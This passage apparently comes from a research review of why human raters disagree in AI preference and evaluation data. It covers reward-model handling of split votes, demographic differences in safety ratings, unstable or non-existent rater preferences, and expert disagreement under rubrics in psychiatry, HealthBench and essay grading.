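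Length was the most common cause in both datasets. Arena's length correction estimates one average effect for all voters, so it can't account for some people wanting the 356 words and others wanting the 53.

The frequencies are rough. Three of the researchers independently labelled the causes for 50 more pairs from each dataset, and they often disagreed about why the raters had disagreed (their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58). The frequencies also depend on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection designed to elicit harmful answers, which probably explains why disagreements over safety and kinds of refusal appear there but not in HelpSteer2.

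### How reward models score divided pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give two responses very different scores when raters agree on the better one, and similar scores when raters are divided. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs of responses. For one model, trained to predict a single combined HelpSteer2 score for each response, the two scores differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.34 points when raters had significant preferences in opposite directions.

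For the Bradley-Terry models, AUROC measures how well the gap between scores separates divided pairs from agreed ones. It is the chance that the gap ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen agreed pair. A Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, both below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the size of the gap did not help identify divided pairs.

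Training on every rater's vote made almost no difference to this problem, with scores of 0.438 and 0.489. It should have fixed it, because the Bradley-Terry loss for an even split is lowest when the two responses get equal scores. It probably failed because the model has to judge new pairs by general features. If detailed answers win on average, the model will score a detailed answer well above a short one, even for a request that divides people.

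Zhang and colleagues' alternative is a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one number. It gives response A a mean μ_A and a spread σ_A, and does the same for B. The expected gap is μ_A − μ_B, and during training the spread of the gap is

spread = √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

where ρ is higher when more raters called the pair a tie, because people tend to judge similar responses alike. A gap of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, a gap from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts the means and spreads so that the predicted shares of each verdict match the raters' actual verdicts.

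The table shows what this implies for two pairs that both have an expected gap of 1 in favour of A.

| Predicted verdict | Spread of 0.5 | Spread of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 16% | 40% |
| A slightly better | 68% | 20% |
| Tie | 16% | 17% |
| B slightly better | under 1% | 12% |
| B significantly better | under 1% | 11% |

A Bradley-Terry model with a one-point gap would predict a 73% chance that a rater prefers A, whether nearly everyone mildly prefers A or people are sharply divided. The distributional model can predict which of the two is true.

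On MultiPref, this model picked the preferred response about as often as the Bradley-Terry model (66.4% against 66.3%) and raised AUROC by 0.16, to 0.615. On HelpSteer2, another distributional model, which predicts how many raters will give each score from 1 to 5, raised AUROC by about 0.16, to 0.648, but was slightly less accurate at picking the preferred response. These gains look larger than they are because the standard models' AUROCs were worse than guessing. An AUROC of 0.615 is useful for listing requests that may divide people, but too low to establish that any particular pair of responses would.

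### Refusals and offensive content

Zhang and colleagues used a distributional model to predict which requests in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests graded by an LLM judge, would produce the most disagreement. They read the top 50. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the responses that complied. On six ambiguous requests, one model asked the user what they meant, and it lost on five. A developer whose model refuses or asks for clarification as a matter of policy would therefore lose points even if many users agreed with the policy.

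Whether a refusal is right often depends on how harmful or offensive the content would be, and people's backgrounds affect how they judge that. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues recruited 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups. Each person rated the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104 ratings per conversation.

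In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agreed. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 61 raters called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. If a developer had hired only three raters and taken the majority verdict, the label would be "unsafe" about 78% of the time with three raters from the Black group, but about 30% of the time with three from the White group. The dataset would contain only the majority label, with no sign that it depended on who was hired.

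Few conversations are likely to show such a clear difference. Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of ethnicity or gender alone across 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, but some combinations of the two did matter. South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call a conversation safe, and East Asian women's odds of calling one unsafe were less than half those of White men. But the East Asian group had only 24 people, including men, so a few individuals could have had a large effect.

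The majority label from the DICES raters also differed from the label given by the company's own safety experts in 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these cases, the expert said "unsafe" and most raters said "safe". Carelessness is a poor explanation, because careless mistakes mostly cancel out among 104 people. The experts may have recognised dangers that the public missed, in which case their labels are better. Or they may have been stricter about offence, in which case it isn't obvious that their view should prevail. The labels alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

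Larger samples also show differences between groups, but people within each group disagree too. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. By their estimates, men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. However, agreement about toxicity was low within the groups they compared, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44. A developer who collected ratings only from women, or only from conservatives, would still be averaging over people who disagree. This is one reason for the interest in reward models for individual users and in simulated juries of raters.

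Ali and colleagues also trained models on the toxicity ratings. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. Some of the difference may come from having more data, since there were 5,475 ratings for 1,761 responses and a majority vote leaves at most one label per response. The comparison also treats less toxicity as better for everyone, although the raters disagreed about what was toxic.

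### Political answers

People with opposing politics often disagree about the best answer to a political question, but they can agree about which side an answer favours. In *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the Polarization Research Lab reports on 180,126 ratings by 10,007 Americans, who compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned towards the Democrats. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. A short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans.

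Perceived slant may therefore be easier to grade consistently than overall quality. But the two parties agree only as groups, and individual members may still differ. Perceived slant is also not the same as error. If the evidence on a question favours one party's position, an accurate answer will look slanted, and a policy trained to seem neutral could learn to leave the evidence out.

### When several answers are acceptable

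Two raters who would be happy with either of two answers, but have to pick one, may choose differently without objecting to each other's choice. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, June 2026) argues that standard preference data hides this. One of its examples is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. A reward model that learns to favour one date will penalise a defensible answer.

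The researchers took topics from Malaysian online discussions and had three language models respond to each prompt. Twenty Malaysians rated the responses, with three assigned to each of 107 prompts. They marked each response as acceptable or not instead of choosing a winner. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to two or more of the three raters. Picking a single winner on those prompts would discard at least one response that most of the raters had accepted.

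The 79% is weaker evidence than it appears. The raters accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. The result shows that the raters were fairly easy to satisfy, but not that the accepted responses reflected different cultural perspectives.

Chua and colleagues also report that picking a winner for each prompt distorts the ranking. Responses labelled A won on 57 prompts and those labelled B on 36, although raters accepted B slightly more often overall. But 44 prompts had a tie for first place, so these totals depend heavily on how the researchers broke ties. Giving ties to the first response listed would favour A.

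The raters' written reasons are better evidence of different perspectives. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted a practical business answer, and two also accepted one that discussed the language's role in national identity. The researchers picked out only a few such examples, so it isn't clear how common they are. Still, a preference pair records only which answer a rater thought was better, not whether the rater found either one acceptable.

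### Separating differences from mistakes

Some disagreement is error. A rater may misread the request, miss a false claim or click the wrong button, and a developer who treats every dissenting label as a perspective will preserve these mistakes. Perspectivists accept this and check for careless raters. Aroyo and Welty flagged raters who consistently disagreed with the crowd and didn't generally agree with anyone else either. The DICES researchers removed people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. These checks don't catch the occasional mistakes of raters who are usually careful.

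In Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy, errors contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that fewer than a quarter of disagreements are pure annotation error. But the error category covers mistakes in the responses, such as a made-up fact that some raters noticed and others didn't. A rater who skims a long but accurate answer has also made an error, and the taxonomy has no category for it. Two raters may also notice the same mistake and differ over how much it matters, which is a difference in standards rather than a rater error. The share of disagreements caused by rater error could therefore be higher or lower than these figures.

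The share must also vary with the task. Stiennon and colleagues settled most of their disagreements over summaries through discussion, but they were a small group with a shared aim, and they could check each summary against the original text. Discussion is unlikely to settle how long an answer about necklaces should be.

With only a few raters per item, a developer can't tell from the labels whether a disagreement is legitimate or an error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which examines posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive, acknowledges that a 2–1 split could mean that one person misread the post. Asking raters for their reasons helps, as Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did in *VariErr NLI*. Their raters labelled whether one sentence follows from another and explained each label they chose. In a second round, the raters judged whether each explanation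 was a valid reason for its label. If two different labels both have valid explanations, the disagreement is legitimate, while a label without a valid explanation is an error. This takes much more work than collecting labels alone, and GPT-4, the best automatic method they tried, was worse than people at finding the errors.

When a rater disagrees with others in a consistent way, the pattern is evidence of a real difference between them. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), for example, one psychiatrist was harsher than the others across hundreds of answers. But a rater who would choose differently next week has no stable perspective to preserve. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that developers should check whether raters' choices are stable before building reward models around individual raters.

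## The view that many ratings record no settled preference

Majority votes and reward models that predict a spread of opinion both assume that every rater has a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this assumption often fails, so developers should test it before deciding how to combine ratings. They base their argument on sixty years of research in which people readily answered questions they had no opinion about.

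### Answers without opinions

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, interviewers asked the same American voters the same policy questions. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. The political scientist Philip Converse concluded that many voters had no view and answered more or less at random, to be polite or to hide their ignorance. He called such answers non-attitudes.

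*Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the debate, gives Converse's reasons for ruling out real changes of mind. Overall support for each policy barely moved, and answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. His simplest model divided the public into people with fixed opinions and people who answer at random, as if tossing a coin. On this model, if 65% of people repeat their answer, only 30% have a fixed opinion, because half of the other 70% repeat theirs by chance.

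Other researchers attributed the instability to vague questions, which someone with a definite but moderate opinion may answer differently each time. *The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008) averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same broad issue and found that much of the instability disappeared. A voter can therefore have a stable view of the government's role in the economy but give unstable answers to any single question about it.

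People are also reluctant to admit they have no opinion. Smith reports that when a survey explicitly offers "don't know" as an answer, the share choosing it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. A rater who must choose between two responses can't give that answer.

### Preferences made on the spot

Sometimes people do have reasons for an answer but combine them only when asked, so how the question is asked affects the answer. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players chose between two bets and later named the lowest price they would accept for each. The safe bet offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The long shot offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

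The safe bet and the long shot both gain 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But 87% of those who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the odds. Economists who tried to eliminate such reversals finally succeeded in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but few rating jobs have all three. A rater might likewise prefer response A in a direct comparison but give response B the higher score out of 100.

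Raters can also have settled preferences but interpret the same question differently. Asked which response is more helpful, one may look for information and another for emotional support. Psychologists call this measurement non-invariance because the same question measures different things in different people. A clearer question fixes this without requiring a separate reward model for each rater.

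### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues turn these findings into four categories, with a test and a treatment for each.

| Kind of response | What happened | Test | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no preference but had to answer | Ask again later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view from whatever stood out at that moment | Ask again in different words | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
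| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the task or the form distorted the answer | Change the order of the responses | Fix the form or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The answer reflects the rater's values or taste | The answer survives the other tests | Train on it and preserve real disagreement |

The tests don't always distinguish a non-attitude from a very unstable constructed preference, since both can produce the same scores, so the researchers also consider whether anyone could plausibly care about the content. None of the tests detects non-invariance, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent. Developers would have to interview raters or compare how different groups respond to the same items to find it.

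Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items would identify the least reliable raters and add only 5% to 10% to the cost.

### Scores for similar prompts

They looked for instability in two existing datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people talked to language models about topics of their choice and scored the answers. For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100.

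Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM and PluriHarms for similar prompts that the same person had rated. They used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They counted two prompts as similar if the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 for identical prompts, was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. Scores at least 15 points apart counted as inconsistent. By this measure, the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs and the median PluriHarms rater on 36.7%.

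These rates overstate how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, four models answer each opening prompt, so two scores for one prompt may belong to different answers. A rater who gives a good answer 85 and a poor one 40 is doing the job properly. The main PRISM count covers 683 similar pairs. Of these, 136 (20%) were inconsistent, and only 65 of those 136 had identical responses. The 56.4% seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, 54.9% of which were inconsistent. That pool may consist mostly of different answers to the same prompt, since four answers make six pairs and PRISM's 8,011 conversations would give about 48,000 pairs from opening prompts alone.

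PluriHarms has a similar problem. A language model wrote 11 versions of each original prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and Li and colleagues allowed up to two versions of each into the dataset. Two similar prompts may therefore differ in harm by design. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven similar pairs, which gave 673 comparisons, and judged that the prompts in four of the pairs really differed. One of these pairs asks for two stories about children tormenting a cat, one far more graphic than the other. On the four pairs, raters scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher about 106 times. These ratings were correct by Ghafouri and colleagues' own standard, but they make up 44% of the 240 comparisons that counted as inconsistent.

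The three pairs of prompts classed as equivalent are better evidence. For these pairs, 70.8% of the scores were within 15 points of each other, and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan to boost its power by manipulating boron levels, although both involved defeating safety systems. It's hard to see a considered judgment behind that. But a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and raters scored the first reactor prompt 15 points higher on average, so some may have seen a real difference.

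The clearest contradictions are 44 cases in which a PRISM rater scored one model's identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person scored a polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, all of them on small talk or factual questions. They selected only inconsistent cases, so the 44 can't be used to estimate how often raters contradict themselves. A greeting's score may also depend on which other greetings were on the screen.

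### Dropping inconsistent raters

The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and moves the mean rating by 13.2 points. This part of the study uses a different measure. The researchers sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores

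A low ratio means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme, but those prompts can differ greatly in harm. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a request for prevention advice to a request for instructions. A strict rater who scores them 85, 88, 90, 92 and 95 has a variance of 12. A rater who judges case by case and scores them 10, 30, 55, 75 and 95 has a variance of 926. If the expected variance is 800 for both, their ratios are 0.01 and 1.2, and the second rater looks inconsistent because they distinguished between the prompts.

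Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than raters with above-median ratios. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that unstable raters are more permissive. It could also mean that some people consider almost anything on a sensitive theme harmful, while others look at the details. Dropping the raters with high ratios would then remove a real viewpoint as well as noise.

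The effects of filtering also look smaller than the headline figures. Since 13.2 points is the gap between two halves of the raters, dropping one half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The researchers also repeatedly drew five raters and labeled each of the 150 prompts by majority vote. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 labels, or 11.3%, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. Li and colleagues had also chosen mostly borderline prompts, whose labels flip easily. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce a better reward model.

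### Weak preferences and coin tosses

A rater who picks response A 75% of the time is inconsistent, but still favours A. Random-utility models such as Bradley-Terry treat this as a weak preference, which a reward model can learn from enough labels.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often the right way to treat a constructed preference, and that training on it can be defensible. But they argue that a random-utility model can't distinguish a weak preference from a non-attitude, or from a choice that depends on something the policy shouldn't learn, such as the wording of the question.

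Random ratings from people with no settled preference are probably a smaller danger than a shared habit, such as picking the longer response, because only the random ratings cancel out over many labels.

### Asking the same rater twice

The most direct test is to show a rater the same pair of responses twice, but the most widely used preference datasets rarely include repeats. One exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use stored information about them. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices.

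| First verdict | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The 68% is close to Converse's 13 in 20 and just as ambiguous. If people either have a fixed preference or toss a coin, only 36% of the choices reflect a fixed preference, and most of the labels carry no information. But if everyone has a weak preference and picks their favourite 80% of the time, their two choices also match 68% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. In that case nearly every label carries some information. The political scientist Benjamin Lauderdale and his co-authors likewise treat unstable survey answers as a mixture of measurement error and non-attitudes. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a mismatch, so random answers would have matched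 less than half the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They are concerned about ambiguous or value-laden questions, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or emotionally supportive. In the retest, strong preferences were more stable than slight ones, which is consistent with their concession, but with ten people the difference could be chance.

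Judgments against fixed definitions seem more stable. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person sorted news articles by topic twice, and the two sets of labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80. On that scale, the 68% agreement above would be about 0.36 if chance agreement were 50%.

Raters who disagree with each other can still be consistent individually. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were. They agreed little about similarity of meaning (alpha = 0.329), but individual raters were highly consistent when they later saw the same pair in reverse order. The raters seem either to have had different settled standards, as perspectivists would expect, or to have understood "similar" differently.

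*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters recognise their own choices. Fifty people compared AI responses and then explained their verdicts. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the chosen one. The raters noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. One rater chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet.

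This is a problem for methods that rely on raters' explanations to separate legitimate disagreement from error. It is weaker evidence that the choices were arbitrary, because the experiment measured whether people noticed a swap. Someone may forget which of two unfamiliar texts they preferred and still choose the same one if asked again.

Unstable individual choices can also add up to a stable result, as votes in an arena do. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split people's preferences into random halves, compared the overall results, and found a reliability of about 0.97. This figure doesn't rule out a habit that most raters share, because such a habit would show up in both halves.

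## Do experts agree, and do clearer rubrics help?

Experts judging work in their own field should seldom have to make up an opinion on the spot. If experts using the same clear rubric agree with each other, developers can grade professional advice much as they grade maths, though more slowly and at greater cost. When experts disagree, the rubric may be vague, the case may lack a detail they need, or they may want different things from a good answer. Rewording the rubric or adding detail to the case can fix the first two problems, but not the third.

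### Three psychiatrists and a shared rubric

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts agree in a field where bad advice can be fatal. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from inattention to suicidal thoughts, and collected 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. The rubric described each point on each scale, and the psychiatrists had spent 90 minutes practising with it and discussing their differences.

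The three psychiatrists still agreed poorly. The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist's scores and for the average of all three. Jafari and colleagues count an ICC below 0.40 as poor and 0.60 or more as good.

| Factor | One psychiatrist | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.41 |
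| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Practical next steps | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.56 |

Some of the low agreement may reflect responses of similar quality, which lower any ICC. The disagreement looks milder in points, with scores typically about half a point from the average of the three experts. The distance was 0.60 for responses to suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention-deficit disorder. Jafari and colleagues conclude that experts disagree most where the stakes are highest, although responses about hallucinations were just as disputed as those about suicide.

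The psychiatrists' scores differed most on boundaries, meaning how clearly a response states its own limits. Psychiatrist A's scores averaged 3.8 and psychiatrist C's averaged 2.1. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required the response to remind the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

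Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.20, and the researchers write that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. But alpha can also be negative when raters differ only in how strictly they score. If one rater gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2, they never disagree about which response is better. Yet alpha is about −1, because their scores for the same response always differ, while two scores drawn at random from all the scores match half the time. The ICC for boundaries is tiny but positive, so the psychiatrists' scores did rise and fall together slightly, and the main difference was that C applied a stricter standard.

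### What the interviews add

In the interviews, the psychiatrists described three outlooks. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure if it made the user close the chat. C stressed how little a chatbot knows about a user's culture and circumstances.

Wu's experiment with swapped responses showed that people can sincerely defend choices they never made, so explanations given afterwards need support from the scores. The scores support C's explanation on boundaries, because C's rule would produce this long run of 2s if few responses contained the reminder. The evidence on harm is weaker. C gave the highest scores of the three for severity and likelihood of harm, 4.73 and 4.78, and Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that C saw the most danger. But they describe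 5 as the best score on every factor in the rubric. If C used the scale that way, C saw the least danger, and the scores don't show one consistently strict outlook.

Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof, since three raters are enough to show that trained experts with a careful rubric can disagree this much. But the sample is too small to show how common each outlook is, and the researchers chose the three for their different specialties and approaches. With only one person per outlook, we can't tell whether attention to culture makes psychiatrists strict about disclaimers or whether C is strict for some other reason. Each psychiatrist also scored each response only once, so C might have given different scores a month later.

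Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because to agree, one psychiatrist would have to give up a clinical philosophy. The dispute over boundaries looks more manageable. A rubric could ask separately whether the response says it comes from an AI and whether it refers the user to a professional. A and C would probably answer both questions the same way. They would still disagree about how many points the reminder deserves, but that could be settled once in the rubric rather than disputed for hundreds of responses.

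### Physicians' verdicts in HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with physician-written criteria, already works in this way, and its physicians still disagree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a response met one of the benchmark's 34 agreed criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, each of which is one response judged on one criterion. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance agreement is about 65% and kappa is only about 0.37.

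To find the source of the variation, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model of the form

verdict = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Neither accounted for the remaining 81.8%. Few physicians were generally strict or lenient, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

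The 81.8% includes more than disagreement between physicians. The model has no term for the quality of the response, so a response that every physician fails for the same obvious omission also adds to the remainder. The rate of disagreement allows a rough correction. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a pair of graders is half the rate at which they differ, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. By this estimate, about 61% of the variance comes from physicians judging the same case differently, and the other 39% comes from differences between cases on which they agreed.

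Most of the disagreement has no known cause. Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect when physicians graded within their own specialty, though they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded. The wording of the criteria and the length of the responses predicted disagreement only weakly.

Missing information was the best lead. Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations according to the kind of uncertainty involved.

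| Kind of uncertainty | Cases with disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% | 2.55 |

A user might write only that their chest feels tight after running. If one physician pictures a healthy student and another pictures a 60-year-old heavy smoker, they will disagree about whether the response should have sent the user to hospital. Psychiatrist B described the same problem, saying that raters have to imagine who will receive a response and may imagine different people. But when the evidence on a treatment is mixed, both physicians know this and can agree that the response should say so.

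This pattern is suggestive, but missing context explains only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. The comparison also wasn't an experiment. Conversations that lack information probably also have different criteria, such as whether the response asks for more details. Physicians disagreed about criteria of that type more than any other, perhaps because they are harder to apply.

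### Why the two studies point to different causes

Jafari and colleagues blame clinical outlook for the disagreement, while Borgohain and Mariathas find that the individual physician hardly matters. Much of this contradiction disappears because the 2.4% covers only general leniency. A physician who is strict about disclaimers and lenient about everything else may be average overall, so this figure would miss the difference. When Borgohain and Mariathas let physicians be strict on some criteria and lenient on others, these differences accounted for about half of the 15.8% previously credited to the criteria, roughly three times the share for general leniency.

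The grading tasks also differed. "Empathy" and "boundaries" are broad terms, so a psychiatrist who scores them from 1 to 5 has to decide much of the standard themselves. The HealthBench physicians answered yes or no to narrower questions. OpenAI had kept only criteria that physicians agreed were important, so many conflicts over standards would have been settled before the grading began.

The number of graders per response also matters. All three psychiatrists scored all 360 responses, so a consistent habit such as C's is easy to see. In HealthBench, 94% of cases had exactly two graders, which is too few to tell whether a disagreement comes from a one-off mistake or a firmly held view. Mistakes could account for much of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, and repeated their own diagnosis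 only 53% of the time. HealthBench can't measure this kind of inconsistency because no physician graded the same case twice.

### Agreement within a single answer

Agreement can vary as much between criteria as between fields. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) reports how closely human raters agreed on 631 German answers by economics and medical students. The answers were not AI output, and the raters were trained student assistants and doctoral students, but several of them applied the same written criteria to each answer. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for some of the criteria in the four economics tasks.

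| Criterion | Energy saving | Pilots' pay | Start-up location | Wind park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a serious attempt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Refers to the problem | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Reaches a clear conclusion | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Argues coherently in economic terms | 0.17 | Not rated | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Overall score | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Raters mostly agreed on whether a student had made a serious attempt but disagreed on whether the argument was sound. The exception was pilots' pay, where the raters were unanimous on 93% of answers but the agreement score was only 0.15 because nearly all the answers passed.

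The formal criteria weren't always easy to agree on, though. On the energy-saving task, raters agreed barely more than chance on the yes-or-no question of whether an answer reached a clear conclusion, apparently because one rater understood "conclusion" differently. In medicine, where most criteria ask whether the student named a particular diagnosis, test or treatment, 32 of 72 agreement figures were at least tentatively acceptable, compared with 5 of 31 in economics. Even in one task about breathing trouble on Mount Everest, alpha ranged from 0.08 to 0.97. A yes-or-no format doesn't guarantee agreement, and naming something specific to look for seems to matter more. Krumdick and colleagues found a similar division in finance, where graders rarely disputed the numbers.

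The overall score was more reliable than most of the separate criteria it averages because some disagreements cancel out. Legal marking shows the same effect. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports an average gap of 23.9 points between the highest and lowest mark for the same solution, but an ICC of 0.84 for the reviewers' pooled mark.

High agreement can also be largely due to chance. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that at least two of three experts chose the same answer on 92% of multiple-choice questions about cancer research papers. Alpha was only 0.34, a figure the researchers considered misleading. But if each question had three options, at least two of three people answering at random would choose the same answer 78% of the time.

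*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares grading where a rubric gives instructions with grading where it is silent. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 language models marked the same 15 law essays. Where the rubric prescribed how to mark both the result and the reasoning, agreement across all 29 graders was 0.75 (alpha). Where it left the quality of the reasoning to the examiner, two examiners followed one consistent reading of the rubric and the third followed another. 22 of the models scored in or near the pair's range. The instructions produced agreement on the points they covered, but a two-to-one split among examiners can't establish which reading the Bar Council should adopt.

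### Clearer wording without expert input

Developers could try to fill such gaps by rewriting the rubric. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, changed rubrics for grading essays and instruction-following. Adding representative examples and context brought human and model scores closer together, while making the rubric more complex tended to push them apart.

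A criterion's wording can cause grading errors even when the standard is clear. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response failed because it asked follow-up questions, but then marked the criterion as met.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether language models could find and fix unclear wording in rubrics on their own. Claude Opus 5.5 broke most of the rubrics into single requirements, and five LLM judges applied them to sample outputs. Claude then read the judges' reasons and rewrote the requirements on which they disagreed most, and a program added examples where it could find clear ones. The study used human ratings only in the final test.

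| Benchmark | Judges with each other, before and after | Judges with people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.577 → 0.646 | 0.501 → 0.494 |
| Medical responses (HealthBench) | 0.375 → 0.362 | 0.681 → 0.659 |
| Chat about given facts (USR) | 0.659 → 0.685 | 0.730 → 0.735 |

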